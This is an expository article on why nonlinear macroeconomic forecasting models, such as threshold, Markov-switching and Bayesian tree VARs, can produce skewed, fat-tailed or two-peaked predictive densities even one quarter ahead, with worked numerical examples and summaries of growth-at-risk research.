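# Non-Gaussian and multimodal predictive densities from nonlinear macroeconomic models, and why they can appear one step ahead

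## Why a one-quarter-ahead forecast is expected to be bell-shaped, and how it can fail to be

A predictive density is the probability distribution that a model assigns to a future value, given the data so far. In macroeconomics that value is typically next quarter's output growth, inflation or employment. A point forecast is a single number, while a density gives a probability for every range of outcomes, so readers can use it to find a central estimate, an interval, or the chance that output will fall. The horizon is the number of periods between the latest data and the value being forecast, and one step ahead means the next period, usually the next quarter.

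People who use forecasts tend to picture the normal, or Gaussian, bell curve, which has one peak, symmetric sides and thin tails. Many forecasts have this shape. But according to *Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models*, nonlinear models and models with non-normal errors often produce densities that are asymmetric or multimodal, meaning that they have more than one local peak, or mode.

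Forecast densities can have extra peaks even one quarter ahead. *Generative Regression with IQ-BART* (2025) applied a method based on decision trees to the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI). The one-quarter-ahead densities for 2006 to 2009 became multimodal in 2008, during the financial crisis. Multimodality was stronger when the index was already high, which indicates tight financial conditions, and slightly stronger when GDP growth was low. In *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2025) report heavy tails, skewness and hints of a second peak in forecasts for the first quarter of 2018 that assume a burst of financial stress. These shapes are puzzling because the shocks in their model are Gaussian and only one quarter's shocks separate the data from the forecast.

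### One step ahead with a known model

The standard tool for forecasting several macroeconomic variables together is the vector autoregression (VAR), which explains each variable by past values of all of them. In a small VAR for growth and an index of financial conditions, next quarter's growth equals a constant, plus a coefficient times this quarter's growth, plus a coefficient times this quarter's index, plus a shock. The index has an equation of the same form. Because the coefficients are fixed, a one-point tightening of financial conditions changes expected growth by the same amount in a boom as in a banking crisis.

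A nonlinear VAR drops that restriction. Its general form is

y(t+1) = F(x) + e, with e ~ N(0, Σ).

Here y(t+1) is the list of next quarter's values, and x is the initial condition, the recent values of the variables from which the forecast starts. The function F turns x into an expected next value, and e is a normal shock with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ (for a single variable, a variance s²). F can be a curve, a kinked line or a step function. Threshold models put a break in F at some critical value. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer leave the form of F open and estimate it with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which models an unknown function as a sum of many small decision trees. They use 250 trees per equation.

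Suppose a forecaster knows F and Σ exactly. The initial condition is already in the data, so F(x) is a fixed number for each variable. Adding a fixed number to a normal shock slides the bell curve along the axis and does nothing else to it:

y(t+1) ~ N(F(x), Σ).

This is exact however curved or jagged F is, because the forecast depends only on the value of F at one point.

Two steps ahead the argument breaks down. With a single lag,

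y(t+2) = F(F(y(t)) + e(t+1)) + e(t+2).

The second shock still enters additively, but the first now passes through F. If F is linear, so that F(y) = Ay for some matrix of coefficients A, the expression becomes A²y(t) + Ae(t+1) + e(t+2). The two-step density is then still normal, with covariance AΣA′ + Σ, because a sum of normal variables is normal. A nonlinear function of a normal variable is generally not normal, so if F is nonlinear, the two-step density is generally not normal either.

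A staircase with one step makes the effect easy to see. Let y be growth in percent and let s = 1. Suppose expected growth next quarter is 2 whenever growth this quarter exceeds 1.48, and −4 otherwise. The economy currently grows at 2. One step ahead, the density is N(2, 1), a plain bell curve. That curve puts probability 0.7 above 1.48 and 0.3 below it. So two steps ahead the expected value is 2 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3, and after the second shock the density is

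0.7 N(2, 1) + 0.3 N(−4, 1).

This is a mixture, a weighted average of several densities. It has a main peak at 2 and a smaller one at −4, and between them, near −1.2, the density falls to about a seventieth of its height at the main peak. The mean, 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.2, is a poor guide to what is likely to happen, since the density there is only about a fifth of its height at the main peak. A forecaster who set the first shock to zero and ran the model forward would get 2 for the second quarter and miss the bad outcome. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer make the general point that, when F is nonlinear, setting all future shocks to zero does not give the path of expected values.

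### Averaging over what the forecaster does not know

No forecaster knows F. Someone working in the Bayesian way starts with a prior distribution over the unknowns, updates it with the data, and ends with a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to parameter values that fit the data and the prior better. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, set out what follows for the forecast. Write θ for everything unknown in the model, including the function F and the shock variance. Then

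p(y(T+1) | data) = ∫ p(y(T+1) | θ, data) p(θ | data) dθ.

The first term under the integral is the forecast density if θ were known, and the second is the posterior density of θ. The integral averages these forecasts, weighting each by the posterior density of its θ, so the predictive density is a mixture with a component for every possible θ.

Under the equations of Pfarrhofer and Stelzer's model, the one-step density is Gaussian for any single value of θ. But they plot the density averaged over θ, and an average of bell curves with different centres or widths is generally not a bell curve.

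In the staircase example, suppose growth is 2 today and the forecaster knows the two levels, 2 and −4, but is unsure where the break lies. Given the data, the break lies below 2 with probability 0.7 and above 2 with probability 0.3. Next quarter's growth is N(2, 1) in the first case and N(−4, 1) in the second. The one-step predictive density is therefore 0.7 N(2, 1) + 0.3 N(−4, 1), the same density that appeared at two steps with the break known.

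The two densities are identical, so the plotted curve does not show which case applies. In the two-step forecast with a known break, the peaks come from the dynamics of the modelled economy, and more data would not remove them. In the one-step forecast with an unknown break, they come from parameter uncertainty, and enough observations near the break would drive one of the weights to zero, leaving a single bell-shaped density.

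For most models the integral has no closed form, so forecasters approximate it by simulation. They usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo to produce posterior draws, which are sets of parameter values sampled in proportion to their plausibility given the data and the prior. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer use the following recursion.

1. Take one posterior draw, which fixes a particular function F and a particular covariance Σ.
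2. Compute F(x) at the last observed data and draw next quarter's values from N(F(x), Σ).
3. To go further ahead, add those simulated values to x as if they were data, compute F at the new x, and draw again. Keep the same F and Σ along the whole path.
4. Return to the first step with a new posterior draw, and repeat many times.

The values from step 2, pooled over all repetitions, are a sample from the one-step predictive density. Martin and colleagues describe two ways of turning such output into a curve. One averages the bell curves, one per posterior draw. The other simulates a value from each draw and smooths the values with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each value and adds the bumps up. Averaging the bell curves is safer for finding peaks, where the model allows it, because kernel smoothing can blur two nearby peaks into one if the bumps are wide and can leave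 spurious bumps in a thin tail if they are narrow.

Pfarrhofer and Stelzer suggest that initial conditions are one reason for the odd one-step shapes. For a given F, an observed initial condition only sets the location of the bell curve, so it cannot produce these shapes alone. But it also determines how much the posterior draws of F disagree. The draws give similar answers near values that the economy has visited often, which keeps the mixture close to a single bell curve, but they can differ widely at values with few precedents.

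### Other ways to get a mixture one step ahead

A forecaster may know every coefficient in a model and still not know which regime the economy is in. In a Markov-switching model, for example, growth may follow one equation in expansions and another in recessions. If the probability of a recession next quarter, given the data so far, is 0.3, the forecast mixes the two equations' densities, with weights of 0.7 for expansion and 0.3 for recession. Better estimates of the coefficients would not remove a second peak in this mixture, but a clearer signal about the current regime would.

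The starting value can also be uncertain. Statistical offices revise their first estimates of GDP, sometimes by a lot, so a forecaster in real time has a distribution for current growth rather than the single number assumed above. That distribution passes through F just as the first shock does in a two-step forecast. If the staircase breaks at 1.48 and measured growth is 2, with a normal error of standard deviation 1, the one-step density is again 0.7 N(2, 1) + 0.3 N(−4, 1).

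Forecasters also average across whole models. Martin and colleagues give the formula, which weights each model's predictive density by the posterior probability of that model. If one model produces a bell curve centred on mild growth and another produces one centred on contraction, their average can have two peaks.

The remaining routes to a non-Gaussian forecast change the shocks, and some need no uncertainty about parameters. The simplest is a non-Gaussian shock. If e has fat tails, so does y(t+1), because F(x) only shifts the shock's distribution. In *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026), for example, a random factor rescales the variance of each period's shock. Averaging over that factor gives a Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than the normal.

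The size of the shocks can also affect the mean. In *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026) let volatility, the changing size of the shocks, affect the variables' expected values as well as their variances. When next quarter's volatility is uncertain and affects next quarter's mean, the forecast is a mixture of normals whose centres and widths move together, which skews it. On twenty quarterly US series, their model forecast more of the variables better than a standard VAR with changing volatility did during major disruptions such as 2008, which is some evidence that volatility's effect on the mean matters in bad times.

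Causal-noncausal VARs, which are used for series with bubbles, are another exception. In these models, current values depend on future shocks as well as past ones. *Nonlinear Fore(Back)casting and Innovation Filtering for Causal-Noncausal VAR Models* (2022) derives the one-step density for given coefficients as the density of the shock multiplied by a factor that depends on the value to be forecast. Outside the Gaussian case, this product generally has several modes.

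Finally, a conditional forecast, which assumes a future value or path for one or more variables, can be non-Gaussian depending on how the assumption is specified. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer show that if the assumption is an exact value, the other variables remain jointly normal for any given parameters. If it is a range, the constrained variable follows a truncated normal distribution, so the forecast is no longer normal even when the parameters are known.

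### What mixing does to the spread, the tails and the symmetry

The effect on the spread follows from the law of total variance. For any mixture,

Var(y) = average of the component variances + variance of the component means.

In the example, each component has variance 1. The means, 2 and −4, lie 1.8 above and 4.2 below the overall mean of 0.2, so the variance of the means is 0.7 × 1.8² + 0.3 × 4.2² = 7.56. The total variance is therefore 8.56, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from not knowing which component applies. The forecast's standard deviation is about 2.9, compared with 1 for a forecaster who knew the component.

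Mixing over variances fattens the tails. The usual measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, which equals 3 for every normal distribution. For normals that share a mean but differ in variance it is

kurtosis = 3 × (average of s⁴) / (average of s²)².

The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the ratio is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever the variances differ. If a shock's standard deviation is 1 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1, its kurtosis is 8.3, and it falls more than three overall standard deviations from the mean with probability 1.8 percent, against 0.27 percent for a normal distribution. One version of Pfarrhofer and Stelzer's model works in a similar way, with a small probability that the standard deviation of a quarter's shocks is between two and six times its usual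 size.

Strictly speaking, even the textbook linear forecast is not Gaussian, because the variance is unknown and the forecast averages over its possible values. If the data are normal with unknown mean and variance, and the prior is conjugate, the forecast for the next observation is a Student t, as *Bayesian Inference* (2010) shows. The same holds for a linear VAR with the conjugate Normal-Wishart prior. According to *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020), its one-step density has a closed form, while longer horizons need simulation.

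The difference between the t and the Gaussian is often slight in practice. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) replaces the exact multivariate t with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. A t distribution with 168 degrees of freedom, roughly what 42 years of quarterly data supply in the simplest case, has a kurtosis of 3.04, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The t is also symmetric with a single peak, so uncertainty about the coefficients and variance of a linear model estimated on a long sample cannot explain a visible skew or a second peak.

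Mixing normals with different means can make the tails fatter or thinner than those of a single normal with the same variance. The example has thinner tails, with a kurtosis of about 2.0, because both components are centred within about one and a half overall standard deviations of the mean. When two normals have equal variances, the kurtosis of the mixture exceeds 3 only if the smaller weight is below about 0.21. A remote scenario with a probability of 5 percent therefore acts as a fat tail, while one with a probability of 30 percent acts as a second centre.

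Skew comes from unequal weights. Put weight w on the higher of two means and call the gap between them d. With equal variances, the third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the longer tail is on the left) is

w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)d³.

This is zero at w = 0.5 and negative when the higher mean has more than half the weight, as in the example, where the standardised skewness is −0.7. Unequal variances add the term 3w(1 − w)d × (variance around the higher mean − variance around the lower mean). If the bad scenario is also more volatile, the left tail lengthens even at equal weights. The density can be strongly skewed in this way and still have only one peak.

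### When a mixture has two peaks

A mixture of two normal distributions can have a single peak. If both have standard deviation s and their means are at most 2s apart, the mixture has one peak whatever the weights.

The reason is that a bell curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its centre and upward beyond. In an equally weighted mixture of N(a, 1) and N(−a, 1), the midpoint between the centres is zero. If a is below 1, both curves bend downward there, so their sum does too and the midpoint is a peak. If a is above 1, both bend upward and the midpoint is a trough. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) does this calculation with derivatives and confirms that the mixture has two peaks whenever a is above 1, which means the centres are more than 2 apart.

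Above 2s the weights decide. A small component on the slope of a large one may show up only as a shoulder. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, derive the exact range of weights that gives two peaks. Write r for the gap divided by s, and let α = (1 − √(1 − 4/r²))/2. The smallest weight w at which the lesser component keeps a peak of its own satisfies

1/w = 1 + (α/(1 − α)) × exp(r²(1 − 2α)/2).

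| Gap between the means | Smallest weight that gives a second peak |
|---|---|
| 2s or less | none |
| 2.5s | 0.38 |
| 3s | 0.19 |
| 4s | 0.013 |
| 6s | 0.0000014 |

The probability needed for a second peak falls quickly as the gap grows. At the 6s gap of the example, a contraction scenario with a probability of two in a million would still produce a local peak, so a peak does not by itself show that a contraction is likely. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the second peak appears once the gap passes about 2.7s. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) gives a quicker check. When s = 1, there are two peaks if the smaller weight times exp(d²/8) is at least 1. The example passes, since 0.3 × 90 = 27. A mixture that fails the check may still have two peaks.

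When two normals have different standard deviations, a gap between their means of at most twice the smaller standard deviation is enough to give their mixture a single peak, according to the survey of earlier results by Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017) in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*. They also report that a mixture of k normals in one dimension has at most k peaks.

A posterior supplies thousands of components, and their centres usually form a continuous spread. If the posterior for F(x) is normal with variance v, and s is known, the one-step density is also exactly normal, with variance s² + v. Parameter uncertainty then widens the forecast without changing its shape. More generally, adding Gaussian noise of a fixed size to a single variable can merge peaks but never create them. In a model with additive Gaussian shocks of known variance, the one-step density can therefore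 have a second peak only if the posterior for next quarter's expected value has separate clusters, far enough apart that noise with standard deviation s does not merge them.

The number of peaks in a forecast density is an unreliable guide to the number of scenarios behind it. Ray and Lindsay note that a single-peaked, non-normal density is compatible with either one homogeneous group or two overlapping ones. A joint density for several variables can also have more peaks than scenarios. Améndola and colleagues give an equal mixture of two bivariate normals, each stretched along a different axis, that has three peaks. Two lie near the centres of the normals, and the third lies where their ridges cross. A joint density for growth and inflation could therefore have a peak at a combination of values that is not the centre of either scenario.

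## Threshold and regime-switching models of output growth

Economists often describe output growth with two equations, one for ordinary times and one for bad times, and a rule for switching between them. In a threshold model, the rule depends on the data, for example on whether growth this quarter is above zero. In a Markov-switching model, it depends on an unobserved regime. Both models can give a forecast density with two peaks one quarter ahead, but a threshold model does so only if the starting value or the parameters are uncertain.

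### Threshold and smooth-transition autoregressions

An autoregression explains a variable by its own past values. A threshold autoregression, a model that the statistician Howell Tong developed, joins two of them at a critical value c:

y(t+1) = a₁ + b₁y(t) + e if y(t) ≤ c,

y(t+1) = a₂ + b₂y(t) + e if y(t) > c.

The model can also compare c with an older value of growth or a different series, such as an index of financial conditions. At c, expected growth jumps by (a₂ − a₁) + (b₂ − b₁)c. If this expression is zero, the two lines meet and expected growth has a kink instead. A jump can split the possible expected values into two clusters, whereas a kink mostly stretches one side of the forecast distribution and so skews it.

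A smooth-transition autoregression replaces the jump with a gradual change. It weights the upper equation by

G(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(y − c)))

and the lower equation by 1 − G(y). The parameter γ sets the speed of the change, and a very large γ gives back the threshold model. A gradual change is often more plausible for a whole economy, since firms and households do not all alter their behaviour at the same level of growth.

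The staircase example was a threshold model with two flat steps. In a symmetric version, expected growth next quarter is 2 percent if growth this quarter is above 0, and −2 percent otherwise. The shock again has a standard deviation of 1. If growth this quarter is exactly 0.1, the one-step density is N(2, 1), even though growth is just above the threshold.

That bell curve puts a probability of 0.977 on growth above zero and 0.023 on growth below it, so the two-step density is

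0.977 N(2, 1) + 0.023 N(−2, 1).

The centres are four standard deviations apart, so this small weight is just enough to produce a second peak. That peak is only about 5 percent higher than the trough beside it and about a fortieth as high as the main peak, so most readers of a chart would miss it. The weight on the lower component rises to 0.044 three steps ahead and approaches one half at very long horizons.

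### When the starting value is uncertain

Now suppose that 0.1 is only a first estimate of growth, and that the true value is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true value is above zero with probability 0.58, so the one-step density is

0.58 N(2, 1) + 0.42 N(−2, 1).

This density has two clear peaks. A forecaster who treated 0.1 as exact would put the chance of negative growth next quarter at 2 percent, when it is 42 percent.

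The effect disappears quickly as the reported value moves away from the threshold.

| Reported growth | Weight on N(−2, 1) | Peaks | Chance of negative growth next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | two | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | two | 17% |
| 1.0 | 0.023 | two, the lower one barely visible | 4% |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | one | 2% |

With this measurement error, the forecast has two peaks if reported growth is between about −1.1 and 1.1, and one peak otherwise. The same model, with the same parameters, can therefore produce bell-shaped forecasts for years and then a two-peaked forecast in the quarter when growth slows.

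The weight of 0.58 also assumes that the forecaster had no view about current growth before seeing the report, though forecasters usually have one. If the economy was growing strongly a quarter earlier, the model's forecast for the current quarter was N(2, 1). Combining that forecast with a report of 0.1 gives a distribution for true growth with mean 0.48 and standard deviation 0.45, and the weight on the upper component rises to 0.86. The lower peak remains, but it is much smaller than it would be based on the report alone.

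Revisions to GDP can therefore change the shape of a forecast as well as its centre, even when the economy's dynamics stay the same. Suppose the statistical office revises growth from 0.1 to 0.6 and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.25. The weight on the lower component falls from 0.42 to 0.008, and the second peak disappears. If the office instead revises growth down to −0.4, the weight on the lower component rises to 0.95, and the main peak moves to −2.

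In *Switching Macroeconomic Growth and Volatility*, Doz, Ferrara and Pionnier (2025) use a household survey of employment in their model of the US business cycle, partly because it doesn't undergo substantial revisions like the better-known payroll series.

### An uncertain threshold and smaller jumps

Uncertainty about the threshold has the same effect as uncertainty about the starting value, because the regime depends only on the difference between them. If growth is exactly 0.1 and the posterior for c is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the one-step density is again 0.58 N(2, 1) + 0.42 N(−2, 1). If both have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.71 and the weight on N(2, 1) is 0.56.

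The posterior for a threshold is rarely close to normal. The likelihood depends on the threshold c only through which quarters fall on each side of it, so the fit does not change as c moves between two neighbouring observations. If growth has never been between −0.4 and 0.6, the data do not determine where in that range the threshold lies. With a flat prior, a forecast that starts from growth of 0.1 then puts a weight of one half on each regime's component. Thresholds that separate recessions from normal times tend to lie in sparsely observed ranges, so this uncertainty can persist even in a long sample.

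The uncertainty produces a second peak only if the jump is large enough. If the expected values are 0.8 and −0.8 instead of 2 and −2, the centres are only 1.6 standard deviations apart, too close for two peaks whatever the weights. At a reported value of 0.1, the forecast density has a standard deviation of 1.27 and a kurtosis of 2.7, so it looks like a slightly flattened bell curve. The forecaster is just as unsure which side of the threshold the economy is on, but the shape of the forecast barely shows it.

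A smooth transition G between the same levels, 2 and −2, has a similar effect if it is steep. With γ = 20, the weight on the upper level rises from 10 to 90 percent over 0.22 percentage points of growth, which is narrow compared with the measurement error, so the forecast still has two peaks. With γ = 1, the same rise takes 4.4 points. Expected growth is then almost linear over the plausible starting values, and the forecast has one peak and a variance about a quarter larger than that of the shock.

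### Measuring sensitivity to the starting value

Statisticians have a general measure of how much a forecast depends on where it starts. Yao and Tong (1994), in *Quantifying the influence of initial values on nonlinear prediction*, worked on this problem, and Giai Gianetto, Le Caillec and Marrec (2018), in *Estimating the predictability of economic and financial time series*, set out their approach. It compares the predictive densities from two starting values, x and x + δ:

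J = ∫ [p(y | x + δ) − p(y | x)] × log[p(y | x + δ) / p(y | x)] dy.

This is the symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the densities are identical and positive otherwise. If both are normal with variance s², it simplifies to

J = [F(x + δ) − F(x)]² / s².

In the threshold example, the forecasts from 0.1 and 0.3 are identical, so J = 0. The forecasts from 0.1 and −0.1 are centred on 2 and −2, so J = 16, although both pairs of starting values are 0.2 apart.

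For a small gap δ, the divergence is approximately I(x)δ², where I(x) is the Fisher information. In statistics, Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown parameter. Here the starting value plays the role of the parameter. If a small change in the start moves the forecast a lot, then next quarter's outcome carries a lot of information about where the economy started. When both the expected value F and the variance g depend on x, Giai Gianetto and colleagues give

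I(x) = F′(x)² / g(x) + g′(x)² / (2g(x)²),

where the primes denote slopes. The second term captures a starting value that changes the uncertainty of the forecast rather than its centre. In a linear autoregression with one lag and constant variance, I(x) is b²/s² everywhere, so a given measurement error does the same damage in a boom and in a slump. In the smooth-transition example, I(x) at the threshold is γ², or 1 for the slow transition and 400 for the fast one.

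If a forecaster's starting value has a small error variance v, the variance of the one-step forecast rises from s² to approximately s²(1 + v × I(x)). With γ = 1 and v = 0.25, this gives the increase of about a quarter found above. The approximation treats F as a straight line around x, so it can account for a wider forecast but not a second peak. It also fails next to a sharp threshold. At a starting value of 0.1, the slope of F is zero, so I(x) is zero, even though the forecast would change completely if growth were 0.2 lower. A forecaster who suspects a threshold should therefore calculate J for a gap about as large as a typical data revision.

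*Estimation of conditional densities and sensitivity measures in nonlinear dynamical systems* (Fan, Yao and Tong, 1996) presents ways to estimate sensitivity to initial conditions without assuming a particular form for the model. The methods fit simple polynomials to the observations near each starting value. Giai Gianetto and colleagues used local fits of this kind on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index and found a significant relationship between the returns' sensitivity to initial conditions and their volatility.

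### Why this is not chaos

A model does not have to be chaotic to produce a two-peaked forecast, although sensitivity to the starting value is best known from chaos theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chaotic systems are deterministic, nonlinear and sensitive to small changes in initial conditions. The usual measure of chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby paths separate.

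Without its shocks, the threshold example is far from chaotic. A path that starts at 0.1 equals 2 in every later quarter, and one that starts at −0.1 equals −2. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to 4 in the first quarter and then stays constant. Any two paths that start on the same side of zero merge after one quarter.

Later shocks gradually erase the effect of the starting value. The expected values from 0.1 and −0.1 differ by 4 one quarter ahead, and the difference shrinks by about 4.5 percent each quarter after that, so it halves in roughly 15 quarters. Seki, Balakrishnan and Nicolis (1993), in *Sensitivity to Initial Conditions in Stochastic-Systems*, found the same long-run pattern in the noisy systems they studied, where the average gap between initially close paths eventually stops depending on the starting values.

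Random shocks also make Lyapunov exponents difficult to interpret. Giai Gianetto and colleagues describe ecological population models in which an exponent from the raw data and an exponent from the estimated function F lead to opposite conclusions. In *Unifying Lyapunov exponents with probabilistic uncertainty quantification*, Blake, Maclean and Balasuriya (2024) place the exponent in a finite-time framework where both the starting value and the dynamics are uncertain. Because forecasts of next quarter's growth have a short horizon and face large shocks, comparing densities is more useful than calculating a long-run rate of separation.

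### Regimes that nobody observes

James Hamilton introduced Markov-switching models to the study of the business cycle in 1989. In these models, the regime changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current regime. The probability of moving from regime i to regime j is p(i, j). The forecaster sees growth but has to infer the regime.

Hamilton's filter makes that inference one period at a time.

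1. Start with the probability of each regime before this quarter's growth figure arrives.
2. Multiply each probability by the density that the regime's equation gave to the growth figure, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. These are the filtered probabilities, q(i).
3. Apply the transition probabilities. The probability of regime j next quarter is w(j) = Σ q(i) p(i, j), where the sum runs over the current regimes i.

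If regime j has expected growth m(j) and standard deviation s(j), the one-step density for known parameters is the mixture

p(y(t+1) | data) = Σ w(j) N(m(j), s(j)²).

Suppose growth is N(2, 1) in expansions and N(−2, 1) in recessions. An expansion gives way to a recession with probability 0.05 each quarter, and a recession continues with probability 0.8. Before the latest figure, the probability of recession was 0.1. Growth then comes in at −0.5. The recession equation gave this value a density of 0.130 and the expansion equation a density of 0.018, so the filtered probability of recession is

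0.1 × 0.130 / (0.1 × 0.130 + 0.9 × 0.018) = 0.45.

The probability of recession next quarter is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.39. The forecast density is 0.61 N(2, 1) + 0.39 N(−2, 1), almost the same as in the threshold example with measurement error.

If growth had been 2, the filter would have put the probability of a current recession close to zero. The forecast would still give recession a weight of 0.05, because an expansion can end at any time. The two centres are far enough apart for that weight to produce a small second peak. So the predictive density is not a bell curve even when the current regime is known, unless that regime is sure to continue or the regimes' equations are alike.

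Later data usually show which regime the economy was in, but they arrive too late for the forecast. Doz and colleagues ran their switching model on the data available at each date around the 2008 financial crisis. Their rule was to declare a recession once its probability had stayed above 0.7 for three months. The model dated the start of the recession to November 2007, but under this rule they would not have declared it until October 2008. The official dating committee announced it in December 2008.

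In 2000, Chun Shan Wong and Wai Keung Li proposed a simpler model, the mixture autoregression. Each period's growth comes from one of several autoregressions, chosen independently of earlier choices. This is a Markov-switching model in which p(i, j) is the same for every current regime i, so the weights never change. The shape of the forecast can still change with current growth, y, because each autoregression's expected value depends on y. If two autoregressions have expected values of 0.8y and −0.4y, the two values are 1.2|y| apart. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 for each, the forecast has one peak when y is near zero and two when |y| exceeds about 2.25.

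### Regimes in US growth

Growth-at-risk is the study of how the lower end of the growth forecast moves with economic conditions. *Understanding Growth-at-Risk* (Caldara, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) uses a Markov-switching model to forecast average US GDP growth over the next 12 months. The model treats this average as a single value, so the forecast is one step ahead for the model, although the horizon is a year.

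Their forecasts use two monthly indices. The financial index combines stock-market volatility with three measures of credit and funding costs, and rises when conditions tighten. The economic index combines industrial production, retail sales, export orders, unemployment claims and GDP, and falls when activity weakens. The sample runs from January 1973 to May 2019. Growth has its own average, volatility and response to the indices in each of two regimes.

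The indices also affect the probability of changing regime, through the same S-shaped function used for smooth transitions. At the central estimates, the monthly probability of moving from the normal to the bad regime is 6 percent when both indices are zero. It rises to 22 percent if the financial index is three units higher and the economic index three units lower. The same changes lower the probability of leaving the bad regime from 11 to 3 percent. The ranges around these estimates are wide. The model also signalled the bad regime several times in the late 1970s when growth stayed positive.

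Estimated volatility differs greatly between the two regimes. With both indices at zero, growth relative to its ten-year average is N(0.59, 0.64²) in the normal regime and N(−0.99, 2.60²) in the bad one. The means are only 1.6 points apart, and solving for where the mixture density has zero slope shows that it has one peak whatever the weights. If the bad regime has a probability of 0.2, the standardised skewness is −1.7. More than nine tenths of the skew comes from the bad regime's higher volatility, and the rest from its lower mean. At that probability, the chance that growth falls more than 2 points below its ten-year average is about 7 percent, almost all of it from the bad regime.

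A second peak becomes possible when conditions worsen, because growth responds more strongly to the indices in the bad regime. If both indices are one unit worse, the distance between the centres of the two regimes' densities grows to 2.1 points. Even then, the combined density has two peaks only if the probability of the bad regime is between about 0.88 and 0.96. At lower probabilities, the bad regime's density is too spread out to form a peak beside the narrow density of the normal regime. These estimates therefore support a long lower tail much more strongly than they support two separate outcomes.

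Caldara and colleagues compared their approach with quantile regression, which estimates separate equations for chosen percentiles of growth. For the comparison, they used a larger model in which average growth and volatility switch independently, each among three regimes. The two methods gave nearly identical densities for a calm period, and both put the probability of negative growth above 70 percent for the financial crisis. Their results differed for December 2011, after the dispute over the US debt ceiling. Both methods showed lower expected growth, but only the quantile regression showed a marked increase in downside risk.

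The agreement is good evidence that downside risk rises in crises, since the two methods make different assumptions. It can't be used to judge the number of peaks, because Caldara and colleagues turned the percentiles into a density by fitting a skewed Student t distribution, which has only one peak.

In a later version of the study, Caldara, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2023) separate the forecast uncertainty that comes from the parameters, the shocks and the regime. The regime is especially hard to infer in real time because growth over the following 12 months is known only for forecasts made at least a year ago. The forecaster has to start from the regime a year ago and simulate it forward, using the indices observed since.

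New data can change the regime probabilities within weeks. With the data available on 13 March 2020, the model put the probability of the bad regime at 42 percent. By 2 April, after figures on the real economy had shown the effects of the pandemic, it was 94 percent. The outlook was much worse, but there was less doubt about which regime applied. The variance that comes from not knowing the regime is w(1 − w)d², where w is the probability of the bad regime and d is the distance between the centres. For a fixed d, this variance fell by more than three quarters between the two dates.

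### Skew from the economy and skew from estimation

Doz and colleagues argue that a single regime for both growth and volatility cannot describe recessions in calm periods, such as the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001. This criticism applies to the two-regime model of Caldara and colleagues, but not to their larger one. Doz and colleagues let a recession regime and a volatility regime change independently. Both regimes affect a common factor, an estimate of the overall movement in GDP, industrial production, sales, income and employment.

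Doz and colleagues produced forecasts six months before each GDP release from 2007 to 2019, using only the data available at the time. The densities were skewed to the left in recessions even though the model contained no financial data. A version with constant volatility also gave a left skew, which they trace to estimation. The sample contains few recessions, and these varied widely in depth, so the average for recessions is much less certain than the average for expansions. The 95 percent range for the average is −0.76 to −0.33 in recessions and 0.01 to 0.05 in expansions, in the units of the common factor.

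They add that without this extra uncertainty, the whole distribution would only shift down in a recession. This is true if the forecaster knows the regime, but if the regime is uncertain, unequal weights on the two regimes' averages skew the forecast even when both averages are known. Their comparison still separates two causes of skew that look alike on a chart. More recessions in the sample would reduce the skew from estimating the recession average, but would not remove the skew from recessions being more volatile.

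In tests that focused on the lower tail, the model with switching volatility was the most accurate. The version with constant volatility overstated the risk of low growth about as much as linear models understated it.

### Regimes in the shocks

A VAR can also have regimes in its shocks while keeping the coefficients on past values fixed. Chiu, Mumtaz and Pinter (2016), in *VAR Models with Non-Gaussian Shocks*, built such a model for US industrial production, consumer prices, the three-month interest rate and share prices, with monthly data from 1947 to 2015. The model separates the shocks into uncorrelated components, one per variable. Each component has its own regime, which switches it between normal distributions with different means and standard deviations.

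Chiu and colleagues point out that such shocks can be skewed or have fat tails or several peaks. To motivate this, they plot monthly changes in the interest rate since 1990. Small and large cuts were both more common than medium-sized ones, because the central bank either adjusted policy slightly or responded aggressively to a recession. But the plot pools all months, and a pooled distribution can have several peaks even if the forecast for each month has only one.

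In their estimates, the shocks have single-peaked distributions. The shock to industrial production, in annualised percentage points, has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 18.1 in one regime, and a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 5.7 in the other. The means differ by 2.8, far less than twice the smaller standard deviation, so the mixture has one peak. The same holds for the estimated shocks to inflation, the interest rate and share prices. The regimes differ mostly in volatility, so the mixtures have fat tails and some skew.

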